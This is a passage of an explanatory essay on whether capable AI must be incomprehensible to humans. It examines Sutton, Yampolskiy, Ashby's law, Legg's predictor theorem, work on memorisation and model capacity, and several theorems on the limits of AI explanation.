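# Does AI that copes with a complex world have to be incomprehensible to humans?

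## The claim, and what complexity and comprehension mean

AI researchers disagree about whether people can ever fully understand the most capable AI systems. These systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose internal numbers are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. As of December 2026, nobody can fully explain how one of the largest of them works. Some researchers think this is because the field is young, and they expect better tools to help. Others think the problem is permanent. They argue that the world is complicated, so a machine that copes with it must be complicated too, and that beyond some level of complexity no human can understand it.

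The answer matters in practice. Engineers who cannot find the cause of a failure cannot be sure they have fixed it, and a bank that uses AI to help decide who gets a loan may have to explain a rejection to the applicant.

### How a neural network comes about

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. The weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on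 the tokens so far.

Training starts from random parameters. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and computes the loss, which measures how far off the predictions were. For one token the usual loss, in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token, so the loss is 1 bit if *p* was one half and 3 bits if it was one eighth. The program then works out whether to raise or lower each parameter slightly to reduce the loss, makes all the changes at once, and goes on to more text.

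Engineers write this procedure and choose the data and the number of layers, but they do not write the parameters. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares this to gardening, since a gardener can plant, water and weed a tomato without any idea how a tomato plant works. The number of parameters is also hard to picture. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*, a model with 200 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, would cover 46 square miles of paper if printed in 14-point type, roughly the area of San Francisco. The models that Cammarata discusses in *Neural Networks Are Already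 Clean* have trillions of parameters.

### The argument for inevitability

Laid out in full, the argument that such systems must be incomprehensible has four steps:

1. The world is complex, and much of its complexity does not reduce to a few simple rules.
2. A system that copes with the world must hold that complexity in some form.
3. Whatever is that complex exceeds human understanding.
4. No tool, explanation or method of design closes the gap, at least not without making the system worse at its work.

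The conclusion needs all four. A large library holds a great deal of the world's complexity, and people find their way around it.

Many researchers conclude from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that the world's complexity has to end up inside the machine. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, and won the 2024 Turing Award. *The Bitter Lesson* reviews seventy years of AI research in which researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This helped for a while, until general methods using far more computation overtook them. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes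 that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because they are part of an endlessly complex outside world, and that designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

Sutton was writing about how to build AI, and the essay does not claim that people could never understand the result. Two of its details suggest that they might. Sutton says the methods have to find "good approximations", and an approximation can be much simpler than the thing it approximates. Theorems about complex predictors address how much simpler it can be for a given standard of performance. Sutton also describes the chess program that beat Kasparov as the simpler approach. Its procedure ran over an enormous number of positions, but a programmer could describe it briefly. The essay also does not argue for today's chatbots. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*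 page, the host reports Sutton's view that language models are a dead end, and reconstructs the reason as their inability to learn on the job.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the fullest case that AI able to cope with a complex world must be incomprehensible to humans, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes two impossibilities. *Unexplainability* means that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. Both are limited to "certain decisions", and neither applies to a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Yampolskiy mainly has in mind a superintelligent system working in novel and unrestricted domains.

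Yampolskiy's example is a mortgage lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant to approve or reject them. Listing all hundred facts and their weights would explain a decision accurately, but the explanation would be useless because it would be little more than a copy of the network. Naming only the two most important facts would be useful but inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed and a decision based on two facts alone might have been different. Yampolskiy generalises this with an argument from data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a decision together with everything that produced it can form a string that can't be shortened, some decisions will have no exact explanation shorter than themselves. A system could be limited to decisions with short explanations,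 but it would then sometimes miss the best decision.

Exact explanations can also be too long or too hard to follow. A chess machine might justify sacrificing its queen by showing that checkmate follows in twelve moves, which a strong player could verify. Other justifications could be too long for anyone to follow. Yampolskiy notes that any network can in principle be turned into a giant tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

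The counting argument shows that some strings can't be shortened, but not that the decisions of any actual system are among them. Training data is full of regularities, so a trained network is not a random string. Theorems such as the one in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) address this gap by tying the length of a complete explanation to the complexity of the system's surroundings. The argument also depends heavily on the demand for 100% accuracy. If the lender can say that the applicant's debts were too high, and that no plausible change to the other entries would have reversed the refusal, that answers the applicant's question even though it leaves out nearly all the weights.

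AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) presents a more recent version of the whole argument. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which is at least a billion times smaller. If such a reduction were possible, the commentary argues, engineers could probably have built a vastly smaller model in the first place. A summary leaves out the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of what a system encounters, and dangerous behaviour often occurs in those cases. The commentary quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

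### Three senses of "complex"

Size is the simplest kind of complexity and the least likely to prevent comprehension. A phone book has hundreds of thousands of entries, but a child can use it.

The theorems use "complexity" to mean description length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(*x*) of an object or function *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that produces it, so that U(*p*) = *x*, where U is some fixed general-purpose computer. Choosing a different U changes the value by at most a constant. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the digits of pi as an example. They look patternless and never end, but a short program prints them, so they contain only a few bits of information. A random string has no description much shorter than itself. The number of parameters in a neural network sets only an upper limit on its complexity in this sense. A far shorter program might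 compute the same thing as a network with a trillion parameters, but no general procedure exists for finding the shortest one.

A system can also be complex because its parts interact densely. Deleting one entry from a phone book leaves every other entry unchanged. A school timetable fits on one sheet, but moving one chemistry lesson can double-book a teacher, leave a laboratory empty and force another class to move. AI Frontiers uses this sense of complexity when it describes complex systems as countless weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components. So does the writer David Weinberger, whom Yampolskiy quotes on models whose variables affect one another in ways too particular to yield general principles.

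The argument for inevitability tends to treat size, description length and difficulty of understanding as the same thing. A phone book is large and has a high description length, since no short rule generates its names and numbers, but it is easy to understand because each entry stands alone. A program of a few lines can puzzle an expert for a long time. So a proof that a capable system must contain a great many bits does not show that people cannot understand it. Someone would also have to show that the bits depend on one another in ways that make them hard to study a piece at a time.

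### Four grades of comprehension

"Understand" is as slippery as "complex". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" for several different things, often without a definition, and concluded that any claim about it must fix one. Four grades matter here:

- *Whole-system comprehension*: one person can follow everything the system does, from input to output.
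- *Part-by-part comprehension*: a person can understand any single component on looking at it, though nobody holds all of them in mind.
- *Question-level comprehension*: people can answer a particular question about the system's behaviour correctly, from evidence about how it works.
- *Collective comprehension*: a group of specialists, with documents and tools, covers a system that no member understands alone.

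Whole-system comprehension is close to what Lipton calls *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once or, more concretely, take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that a large model may still take few steps to run. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any one case passes through only ten of them. Part-by-part comprehension corresponds to *decomposability*, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable, but not the reverse, since a model can have clear parts and still be too big to think about as a whole. A model's type doesn't determine whether it has either property. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent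 than a compact neural network, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

Lipton also has a category of *post-hoc* explanations, which give useful information about a model without necessarily revealing how it works. These can help with question-level comprehension but are not enough for it, because they can be plausible but false. Collective comprehension has no counterpart in Lipton's scheme. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) defines a very similar idea, in which members of a group understand different things, can find and combine one another's expertise, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing this as people come and go.

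A modern car meets some grades of comprehension and fails others. It fails the whole-system grade because no one person can follow everything that happens in it, from the chemistry of combustion to the software in the brakes. It does well part by part, since a mechanic can take out the fuel pump and explain it, and the manufacturer and its suppliers collectively understand the whole car. A mechanic can also explain a fault without understanding every detail behind it. If a car drifts to the left on a straight road, and drifts to the right after the mechanic swaps the two front wheels, the mechanic can correctly conclude that a tyre is causing the drift. This answer rests on evidence about the mechanism, though the mechanic may have no idea how the layers inside the tyre produce the pull. It is also possible to understand each part and still be unable to explain a fault. A car may stall on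 hot afternoons although every component passes its bench test, because the fault lies in how two of them act together.

### What "incomprehensible" denies

Taken literally, "incomprehensible" denies whole-system comprehension, and people who apply the word to AI usually mean it this way. Dan Mossing of OpenAI, quoted on the Lifeboat Foundation's page, speaks of never fully grasping a model in a human brain. AI Frontiers doubts that an account of a model's mechanism could fit in one person's short-term memory, yet recommends studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. Such study could still answer particular questions well. Yampolskiy's definitions concern single decisions, so they appear to deny question-level comprehension, but they require a perfectly accurate account of each decision, which would have to cover most of the network.

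If comprehension means understanding the whole system, the largest networks have too many parameters for a person to comprehend. Reading 200 billion parameters at one per second, without stopping, would take more than 6,000 years, before any work on how they interact. Only a drastically shorter equivalent description could change that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long had a team whose main aim was to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety within eighteen months.

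But a car fails the same test, and people don't call cars incomprehensible. For the word to be a warning about capable AI in particular, it has to mean that question-level and collective comprehension fail too, so a well-equipped group of specialists could not reliably find out why the system refused a loan, or whether it would act differently when nobody was watching. The four-step argument easily supports the weaker conclusion, but whether it supports the stronger one depends first on how much of the world's complexity a capable system has to contain.

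## Why a capable system must carry the complexity of its world

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An early argument that a system has to match its surroundings comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby analysed regulators, which keep some quantity steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does, or a sailor holding a course. Ashby counted the possible disturbances, the regulator's possible responses and the possible outcomes, and called each count a *variety*. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, eight possibilities make 3 bits of variety.

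Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a floor under the variety of outcomes. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on a reference site about cybernetics, gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety of the outcomes. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as when a thick wall reduces swings in a room's temperature.

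Suppose the wind can push a ship off course by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 8, and the rudder has only two settings, one that does nothing and one that takes off 4 degrees. The sailor does best to correct only for the four strongest winds, which leaves the ship 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees off course. Two settings can't produce fewer than four outcomes, because at least four of the eight winds must share a setting, and those four leave the ship on different headings. In bits, the 3 for the winds minus the 1 for the rudder leaves 2 for the outcomes. If a deeper keel made the winds act in pairs, leaving only four different pushes, K would be 1 bit and the sailor could get down to two outcomes. Without the keel, the sailor would need eight settings to hold a single heading.

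The law rests on the assumption that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. It also concerns only the number of different responses, not how they are produced. For example, the one-line rule "turn the rudder back by as many degrees as the wind pushes" gives a different response to every wind. So a system in a varied world must be able to do many different things, but a short rule might generate all of them. Showing that no short rule can do so requires a theorem about the length of programs.

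### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved such a theorem. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can print. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and outputs a guess at the next symbol. It *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and asked how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits. The answer is about *n* bits, and the proof is short:

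1. Take any predictor *p*. Write a second program that runs *p* before any symbol has appeared and prints the opposite of its guess. The program then feeds that symbol to *p*, prints the opposite of the next guess, and carries on in this way for ever.
2. The sequence it prints defeats *p* at every step. If the guesses run 0, 0, 1, the sequence begins 1, 1, 0.
3. The second program consists of *p* and a few fixed lines that flip each guess. So the complexity of the sequence is at most K(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p*.
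4. Now suppose that *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It does not learn this one, so the complexity of this one must be greater than *n*.
5. Therefore K(*p*) + *c* > *n*, which means that *p* itself has a complexity of at least about *n*.

Randomizing the guesses does not help. The second program can print whichever symbol *p* is less likely to guess, so *p* does no better than a coin toss.

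Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to this minimum. It stores one number, *h*, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that never stop printing. The predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed enough symbols. It then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Writing down *h* takes about *n* bits, and the rest of the predictor takes a few lines. A student could follow the procedure, although there is no general method for calculating *h*. A predictor can therefore be as complex as the theorem requires while nearly all of its complexity is in a single long number.

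Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Building on this, Legg proves that beyond some value of *n*, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, even though such predictors exist. Suppose such a proof existed for *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that certifies a predictor, and print that predictor. The program would need only the axioms, some search code and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the earlier theorem that it needs about a million bits. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system the limit is around 1,000 bits, the length of a short text message.

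Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the guarantee that cannot be proved covers every sequence up to some complexity, and someone who wants to know why a system refused a loan does not need that guarantee.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends on the word "every", because its proof uses a sequence built from the predictor's own code solely to defeat that predictor. Weather and traffic contain nothing like that, although an attacker with a copy of a spam filter can come close.

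A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, though not every sequence of that complexity. Legg's example is a program that always guesses 0. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever, the program makes no mistakes after the first million symbols, even though the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that endlessly repeats one block, however random the block is.

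Legg also proves the much stronger result that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can compute the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After *n* symbols, this predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, discards those whose output disagrees with what it has seen, and predicts the next symbol from the first program left. By the 300th symbol, the 2ⁿ limit allows more steps than the observable universe has atoms, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are ones that nobody could compute in practice. The short predictor is also useless in practice, because it needs all those steps itself and a real system has to answer quickly.

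The theorem also bounds only the learning program. A program that learns repeating blocks stays short, but it has to look back at the block to continue a sequence whose block is a million bits long. Legg's predictors can do this because they receive the entire past as input. A language model runs without its training data. The code that trains it may be short, but whatever the model needs from the data has to be in its parameters, unless it can look things up elsewhere. How much it needs depends on how regular the data is.

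### Why rare cases need memorising

Image classifiers often get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, including examples with wrong labels, while scoring only 50% to 80% on new images. It looks as if they waste effort on memorising. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorising is necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the data has a long tail. Feldman measures how far a learner has memorised the label of example *i* as

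mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *i* after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on *i* after training on everything except *i*]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data.

The argument concerns kinds of case that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose a training set of *n* photographs contains one picture of a potoo, a bird that looks like a broken branch, and nothing else in the data shows that a potoo is a bird. If potoos make up about one in *n* of all photographs, more will probably turn up later, and a learner that has memorised this one will tend to get them right. If the picture is a freak that will never recur, memorising it gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from a single example which is true, so to get the potoos right it has to memorise the freaks as well.

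Feldman puts a price on refusing to do so:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind of case, given that exactly one example of it turned up. It equals E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], where α is the frequency of a kind and *n* is the number of examples. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten possible labels, a learner that does not fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

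The same 1/rank pattern shows that rare cases can make up much of a system's work. For a million kinds of case, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.39, and its first thousand terms add up to about 7.49. The 1,000 most common kinds therefore account for 52% of encounters, leaving 48% outside them. About 32% lie outside the 10,000 most common kinds, and 16% lie outside the 100,000 most common, although each of those rarer kinds comes up less than once in about 1.4 million encounters. A system has to master ten times as many kinds to cover each further 16 percentage points of encounters.

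A system doesn't have to memorise cases just because they are rare. Almost every sum of two ten-digit numbers is new to a learner, but a single procedure handles them all. Feldman's result applies to cases whose labels the learner can't work out from the rest of the data, so it supports the argument for inevitability only to the extent that the world is irregular.

Feldman points to some evidence that real data is irregular enough for memorising individual examples to improve accuracy. Training with *differential privacy* limits how much any single example can affect the model. Models trained this way scored 98% at recognising handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, while the same models trained without it scored 99.2% and 92.8%. The method also adds random noise, so the lack of memorising may not explain the whole gap.

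Li, Luo and colleagues' survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) criticises theories of this kind for lumping valid but unusual examples together with errors. The distinction also matters for comprehension, because a model that memorises mislabelled photographs contains some complexity that comes from careless labelling, and anyone who studies the model has to deal with that too.

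### A long list of separate skills

Feldman's theory covers labels, but a language model also needs skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that such a model learns separate pieces, which they call *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. They hypothesize that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and that its performance depends on which ones it has. They also hypothesize that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the share of text for which it needs the *k*th quantum falls off as a power law, *pₖ* ∝ *k*^−(α+1).

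Together these would explain why the loss of language models falls so smoothly as the models grow. If a quantum reduces the loss from *b* to *a* on the tokens that depend on it, a model with only the first *n* quanta has an excess loss of *b* − *a* on every token that depends on a later one. The share of such tokens is roughly proportional to *n*^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size *N*, and the excess loss falls as *N*^−α.

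Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task with this structure, made of 500 subtasks whose frequency fell steeply from the most common to the rarest. Small networks learned each subtask quite suddenly once they had enough parameters, but performance averaged over all 500 improved smoothly with size. The researchers then examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of about 0.083, excluding the largest model, which did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, an exponent that small implies a very long list of quanta, because halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many.

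The evidence that real language models work this way is tentative. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. Many groups shared a recognisable skill, and group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, but the measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it could not rule out many alternatives.

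This would make a network easier to understand because, as Michaud and colleagues point out, the task would come down to listing its quanta, and people could study even a long list one entry at a time. But they call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest assumption. They also report that performance on most tokens improves gradually over several model sizes, which suggests that many quanta contribute to each of those tokens. And quanta may build on one another, in which case people would have to understand the earlier ones first.

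### How much a parameter can store

The size of a model's file overstates how much information it holds. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by remembering them. They calculated how much shorter a string becomes when a compression program can use the trained model, and counted that reduction as the amount stored. As the datasets grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

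That figure comes from models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits of memory. It is a lower bound, since training may not find the best settings. Doubling the memory to 32 bits per parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of a parameter's memory holds no recoverable training data.

Facts seem to take up more room than random strings. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. This suggests that models store rare facts inefficiently. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

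The most recent measurement agrees with them. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts, each in a form such as "Paris, capital of, France". They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier studies and showed a model each fact up to 40,000 times. Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, and this figure showed signs of levelling off.

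The best current estimate is that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If this holds for models thousands of times larger than those in the experiments, a model with 200 billion parameters could store about 400 billion bits of facts, or 50 gigabytes.

Capacity is the most a model can store, and a capable system may need much less. Training data is also far larger than any model's capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and learned from about 7 terabytes of text, more than 200 times as much. In their experiments on real text, models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then stored less about individual passages and more about the patterns that passages share. This shift from copying towards shared patterns fits Sutton's view that methods should find good approximations to the world.

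### Facts and mechanisms

A sceptic of the inevitability argument can accept all this and reply that most of the bits store separate facts, such as the year a museum was founded, so a large model is mostly a long list of unrelated entries, like a phone book.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers the best evidence for this reply. Li wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, chosen so that reasoning could not produce the answers. For example, a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to specify, and a model must have stored those bits to know the answer. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count.

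Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On standard tests of reasoning and general ability, by contrast, performance per parameter has been doubling about every three and a half months, and Li notes that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. If factual knowledge per parameter had grown at that rate, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by 0.0129 a month.

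So only a model's store of facts seems to have to grow with the world, while the machinery for using them can shrink. In an extreme case, Basareh and colleagues' smallest model that could memorise 49,920 facts kept 99% of its parameters in a table with one row for each entity and relation. The rest of the network had fewer than 5,000 parameters. Large language models can't rely on such a table because they spell out most names from a fixed set of tokens, so the facts have to go into the network's layers.

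The reply has weaknesses, though. Li picked facts that don't compress, so the study doesn't measure what share of a model's parameters store such facts. A smaller mechanism also isn't always easier to understand. Programmers sometimes rewrite a program in as few characters as possible, and the result is usually harder to read than the original.

Compression can also make a model smaller than a plain list of facts while making those facts depend on one another. In some of Basareh and colleagues' datasets, certain facts followed from others, as a person's grandmother follows from the person's parent and that parent's mother. Well-tuned models needed fewer parameters for these datasets. The study did not look inside the models to see why, but presumably they worked out some facts from others instead of storing each one separately. In a model like that, changing a person's parent could also change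 their grandmother.

### Moving knowledge out of the model

Engineers can also keep facts outside the model, in databases and tools that people can read. A bank's system could look up property values, interest rates and the bank's own lending rules. If it used an outdated rate, a clerk could find the entry and correct it without changing the model. Under Ashby's law, the whole system would still need as much variety as before, but much of it would be in records that people can understand one at a time.

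Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues which found that language models are unreliable on less popular facts, and that looking these facts up in an outside source also works well when the models can't recall them. These facts take up the most space in a model for the least use.

But a database helps only with knowledge that people can write down as records. As Hinton's remark about pedestrians suggests, nobody has a list of all the ways a pedestrian can look in the rain, half hidden by a van. Knowing what to look up also takes knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of a drug interaction has no reason to search for it, and a model stripped of its facts could fail to look up what it needs for the same reason.

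The records' effect on the decision also still depends on the model. A log can show that the bank's system retrieved the applicant's debts, but not how much they counted. An engineer can test that by changing the debt figure and running the case again. If the refusal turns into an approval, the debts made the difference. This test answers a question about one applicant, but the rule the model uses to weigh debts against income is still somewhere in its parameters.

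## What the theorems on explanation prove

Even if a capable system has to hold a lot of information, a simpler account of it might be enough for people. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to prove how much simpler that account can be and what errors it must contain.

### Explanation as approximation

Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function *g* that imitates *f* and is simple enough for people. Rao counts *g* as simple enough if its Kolmogorov complexity K(*g*) is below some limit *k*. The *worst-case error* is the largest difference between *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) over all possible inputs. The *average error* is the expected difference when inputs occur with their usual frequencies.

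Suppose *f* is a lender's network and *g* is the rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income". If the rule and the network disagree about 3 applicants in 100, the average error is 0.03. The worst-case error is 1, the maximum, because they disagree about at least one applicant.

Rao's central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation *g* must differ from the model *f* on at least one input if K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. This follows almost immediately from the definitions. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be no more complex than *g*. The theorem doesn't establish how often the two disagree, and a single disagreement among trillions of inputs would satisfy it.

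Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. This fails when some inputs never occur. Suppose the lender's network follows a short rule for everyone under 150 years old, and takes its answers for older applicants from a table of a million coin tosses. The short rule alone is about a million bits simpler than the network, but it agrees with the network on everyone who will ever apply, so its average error is zero. Rao considers such cases in the proof, and argues that the simpler function plus some corrections would describe *f* in fewer bits than the shortest description of *f*. But here the corrections take a million bits, so there is no contradiction.

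Real networks also produce outputs for inputs that ordinary users will never send, such as long strings of gibberish, and an exact account would have to cover those too. People can ignore such inputs for most purposes, but not when defending a system against attack, because attackers search for strange inputs.

Another of Rao's theorems concerns a random table of 2ⁿ yes-or-no answers. Rao's counting argument shows that explanations shorter than about 18% of the table are wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. As stated, the theorem covers explanations even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong, since storing three quarters of the table and guessing "no" for the rest gives an error of only about an eighth. So nobody can drastically simplify a truly random function, but a trained network is not a random function.

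### Dimensions, neighbourhoods and regulators

Rao then turns to smooth functions, whose output changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. One way to explain such a function of *d* numbers, each between 0 and 1, is to cut the input space into small cubes and list the function's value at the centre of each. To keep the error within δ, each side needs at least *L*√*d*/(2δ) cubes. With *L* = 1 and δ = 0.1, that makes 5 cubes for one input number, 64 for two and about 1.1 trillion for ten. The list takes on the order of (*L*/δ)ᵈ log(*L*/δ) bits, so its length grows exponentially with *d*.

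But this shows only that a list of that length is enough. Some smooth functions have much shorter explanations, such as the average of ten numbers, which can be explained in one line. Rao offers a matching lower limit, an error of at least roughly *L*/2^(*k*/*d*) for every smooth function, but a function that always outputs zero is a counterexample, because a short explanation can describe it with no error. Even if the limit held, it would require an explanation of only about *d* log₂(*L*/δ) bits, or 33 bits in the example with ten inputs.

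Some smooth functions need exponentially long explanations. If every cube can hold either a small bump or a small dent, each pattern of bumps and dents is a different function, and specifying one takes about one bit per cube. A trained network could resemble one of these functions or the average of ten numbers, and finding out which requires examining the network. Rao also points out that real data rarely fills the whole space. If data with 1,000 measurements lies close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

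Explaining a model's behaviour near one input should be easier, and Rao claims that it takes only about log(*Lr*/δ) bits within a distance *r*. This is right when *r* is at most δ/*L*, because the output then barely changes and a single number describes it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the space into smaller regions and gives each one a value, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. A weaker claim is still true, and it helps an applicant who wants to know about one refusal. An explanation that has to hold only near that applicant never needs to be more complex than one that holds everywhere.

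Rao's best-known claim may be that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows as models become more complex, but Rao's lower limit on that error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a system that sets prices in cents, the limit is one cent, however complex the system is. For yes-or-no decisions, it is a full error, but a single disagreement on an input that never occurs would count. The result therefore applies only to regulators who demand agreement on every conceivable input. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction, but the article requires "sufficient transparency", which is a much lower standard.

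Rao advises regulators to state what an explanation is for, which inputs it has to cover and how much error they will tolerate. This advice does not depend on the faulty steps.

### A limit set by the right answers

Suzuki and Wang start from the complexity of the world instead of the model. Ignoring small terms, their inequality is

−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + (length of the explanation in bits) ≥ C(*y*|*x*)

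Here *x* is a question, *y* is the right answer and Q is the probability the model assigns to it. C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. The explanation must be completely faithful, so that a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision.

Anyone with the explanation can work out the model's probabilities, and then needs only −log₂ Q more bits to pick out the right answer. The explanation and those bits together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. A good model makes −log₂ Q small, so the explanation must supply the rest of that length.

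The inequality requires little for a single question, because a program can print the answer, so no answer is much more complex than its own length. A loan decision, for example, is one bit, which places no real limit on explaining it. When *x* is a long list of questions, the requirement can be far larger. If a million right answers each contain 9 bits that nothing else reveals, like the founding years in Li's test of obscure facts, a complete explanation of a model that gets them all right needs about 9 million bits.

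Suzuki and Wang compare such lengths with human limits. Someone reading English day and night at 238 words a minute would take in about 4 billion bits a year. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

They concede that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. They think it is high because no program wrote text well before large language models. The theorem also does not cover explanations that are nearly faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

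### Few bits and easy reading

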